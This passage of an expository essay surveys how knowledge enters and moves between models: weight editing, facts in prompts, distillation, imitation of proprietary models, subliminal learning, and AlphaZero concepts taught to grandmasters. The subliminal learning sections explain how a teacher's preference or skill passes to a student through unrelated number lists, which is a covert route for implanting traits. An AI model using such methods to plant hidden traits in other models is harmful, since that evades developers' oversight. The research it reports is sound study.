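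This striking result may be partly due to the model, which had only 83 million weights and broke basic rules of probability before anyone edited it. It might have memorised each person's education and job separately, with no connection through which an edit to one could change the other. Cohen and colleagues used larger models and found that ROME's scores improved with size, but their models dated from 2023 or earlier. Neither set of results shows how well an edit would spread through a current model. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared.

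### Putting the fact in the prompt

A much simpler way to give a model a new fact is to write it in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" in front of the new fact, added their test question, and left the weights unchanged. This did better than any of the editing methods. With LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The much larger GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 percent depending on the type of fact, but it did badly on logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer.

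I think this comparison is more informative than the low scores. LLaMA gets the same fact in both cases but can do more with it when the fact is in the prompt. It therefore already had much of the ability it needed to work out the consequences. Editing its weights did not let it apply that ability to the fact, so the edited model is like Ryle's man who could recite a distance but do nothing with it.

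A fact written in the prompt affects the model only while the text is in its context. The model also needs a good deal of knowledge from training to use the fact. For example, it can't work out Messi's league from "Messi plays for Inter Miami" unless it has already learned which league Inter Miami is in.

### Learning from another model's probabilities

Instead of inserting facts one at a time, developers can train one model (the student) to respond as another (the teacher) does, a procedure called *distillation*. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually improves them, but running many networks is slow and takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a single network to reproduce what the whole group had learned, and significantly improved the speech recognition of a heavily used commercial system. *Distilling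 Model Knowledge* (2015) describes the procedure as if it extracted the knowledge from a cumbersome model and injected it into a more convenient one.

What the student actually receives is a set of probabilities. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph and gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, "wolf" 0.09 and "car" 0.01. The training program compares these with the student's probabilities and computes a penalty, for instance

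KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for each label x and q(x) is the student's. The penalty is zero if they agree exactly. If the student gives "dog" 0.90, "wolf" 0.01 and "car" 0.09, the penalty is about 0.18, and the program adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

A student trained only on the correct label would get no such correction. The usual penalty then depends only on the probability for "dog", so it is about 0.11 whether the student gives more of the remaining probability to "wolf" or to "car". The teacher's probabilities pass on something about how the categories are related that the label "dog" doesn't include. With thousands of photographs, the student can learn many such relations without anyone stating them.

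Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's responses but does not specify how to produce them. Two networks can produce the same outputs and still be organised differently inside, as the two that drew the same skull were. The student must also be able to represent what the teacher has learned, and it needs suitable examples to learn from.

### Imitating a stronger model's answers

Companies that sell access to a language model do not always reveal its probabilities, but anyone can collect its answers and train another model on them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested this method, which then seemed a cheap way to catch up with the leading companies. The paper found that open models trained this way improved in style, persona and instruction following, but much less in factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. People hired to compare the answers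 had trouble noticing the gap, presumably because a confident, well-organised answer looks good to someone who can't check it.

The imitators started from LLaMA, which was considerably weaker than the ChatGPT model they were copying. The paper concludes that the best way to improve open models is to improve the underlying model, and that imitation copies another model's persona well if the two underlying models are equally good. That fits the other cases, since a student who knows little medicine can learn from a few thousand answers how a doctor talks, but not much of what the doctor knows.

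A model's answers can also carry an ability, not only style. *Beyond Owls* (October 2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a copy of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to count letters, and it reached 97.6 percent accuracy. They then had this teacher model answer general instructions unrelated to counting letters, and trained another copy of the original model on the answers. This student model became better at counting letters, though it remained far below its teacher.

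Nobody would have learned to count letters by reading the answers, so the student did not learn this skill from their content. *Beyond Owls* treats this as a case of *subliminal learning*, which researchers first described using lists of numbers.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass a preference to another model through data that does not mention that preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment. They told a teacher model in its instructions that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up of numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of them. They never gave the student the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student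 about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before this training and in 50.4 percent afterwards, under the most favourable of the training settings tested with the model's standard instructions. The change went beyond naming an animal, since students trained by teachers that preferred cats sometimes answered with remarks like "Purrfect!" But some preferences, such as one for dolphins, did not transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

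A model with just two weights, a and b, makes it easier to see how this could happen. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model outputs the number a + b, and its preference for wolves is a. We make a teacher that prefers wolves by raising a to 1, which also changes its output from 0 to 1. We then train a student, starting from the original weights, to output 1. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5. The student now outputs the same number as its teacher, and its preference for wolves has risen from 0 to 0.5, although we trained it only on the number.

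Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem with a similar idea behind it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises it as saying that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. The central step is short if we measure the student's errors by their squares. Let Δ_T be a small change that turned the starting weights into the teacher's, and let J describe how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One small training step changes the student's weights by

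Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T,

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds whatever the training data is about. The student picks up the preference because the same weights affect both the preference and the numbers. If its enthusiasm for wolves had depended instead on a third weight, c, which had no effect on the numbers, the training in the example would have left that enthusiasm unchanged.

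The argument doesn't establish how large the effect will be, and it applies only if the teacher's weights have changed. In the experiment with wolves, the teacher differed from the student only in its instructions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes that in such cases the instruction slightly alters the teacher's chances of choosing each number. These biases are almost undetectable in one list, but over thousands of lists they add up and shift the student towards the preference. Consistent with this, Nief and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers eliminated the effect by excluding from training the digits on which teacher and student would have made different predictions.

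Nief and colleagues think the phenomenon depends heavily on a common shortcut called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). Instead of adjusting all of a model's weights, a developer keeps the original grid of weights W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B has only r columns and A only r rows, and α controls the size of the change. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of r = 8 requires training 64,000 numbers, compared with 16 million for the full grid. The preference for wolves did not transfer at the lowest ranks. Transfer was strongest at a rank of 32, weaker above that, and absent when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the student learns a solution in which matching the teacher's numbers is entangled with the preference, as the two weights are in the example above.

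The preference also depended on context, so it was much narrower than a general love of an animal. During training, each list of numbers had come with the model's standard opening instruction, which says that it is Qwen and was created by Alibaba Cloud. When Nief and colleagues removed this instruction before asking about animals, the share of answers that mentioned wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. They also switched the trained addition on and off at particular words. For the preferences they tested this way, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else removed nearly all of it.

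Researchers disagree about what teacher and student must have in common. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Beyond Owls* likewise found that Nemotron, a model from another family, learned nothing about counting letters from its Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5 percent after training, compared with 9.8 percent before and 9.3 percent for a control model trained on answers from a Qwen model that had not learned to count letters. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training texts, size or architecture, and that the effect does not require LoRA.

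The disagreement might be partly explained by the models used. This last study used base models, which have only learned to predict text, whereas Nief and colleagues used models further trained as assistants. The theorem is compatible with either result, because it proves only that shared starting weights are enough to push the student toward the teacher, not that they are necessary. At present it seems safest to say that a common origin makes transfer much more likely, but that transfer may still happen without one.

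A liking for wolves is not knowledge, since it can't be true or false. But counting letters is a clear example of know-how, and it passed between models in a similar way. This is hard to explain if transfer means handing over content. The lists of numbers contain nothing about wolves, and a person could read all 10,000 without coming to like wolves any better. The lists carry a trace of the process that produced them, which affects only a receiver whose own workings are similar enough to the teacher's.

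### Teaching a machine's chess ideas to grandmasters

Human brains have very little in common with neural networks, so people can't learn from one by this route. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

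AlphaZero chooses a move by using a neural network to explore possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The network produces a long list of numbers as it evaluates each position. The researchers looked for a set of multipliers that, when applied to these lists, gave a higher total along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. They kept as many multipliers as possible at zero so that the result would be simple. They call such a set of multipliers a *concept* and treat other positions that fit the same pattern as examples of it.

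This procedure yields many candidates, some of which fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions. They used distillation, training this student to match the later version's probabilities for each move, and then tested it on examples it had not seen. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For some of the remaining concepts, the student improved as much from a small number of examples as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. It learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

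The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. The test is reasonable but indirect, because grandmasters may know ideas they seldom get to use.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the study. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

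| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined share of puzzles solved rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had suggested. The extra move helps because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept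 solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

Since the second set of puzzles was new, the grandmasters could not have solved them by memorising AlphaZero's moves. They were not given a statement of the idea, or the multipliers, which would have meant nothing to them. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts but admit that the descriptions may not capture them fully. The grandmasters' new ability seems closest to Ryle's knowing how. They gained it much as Collins's physicists learned to build a laser, by seeing how someone who could already do it went about it. They also relied on their extensive knowledge of chess, since a beginner who saw the same solutions would not have understood why the pawn mattered.

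The study is too small to show how well such teaching works in general, and Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier for some players. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The grandmasters may also have improved just because they realised that the puzzles had surprising solutions and started looking for them, though Schut and colleagues think players this experienced do that anyway. A study could test this by showing some players solutions based on unrelated ideas and checking whether they improve as much. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison with their student networks, but not with the grandmasters.
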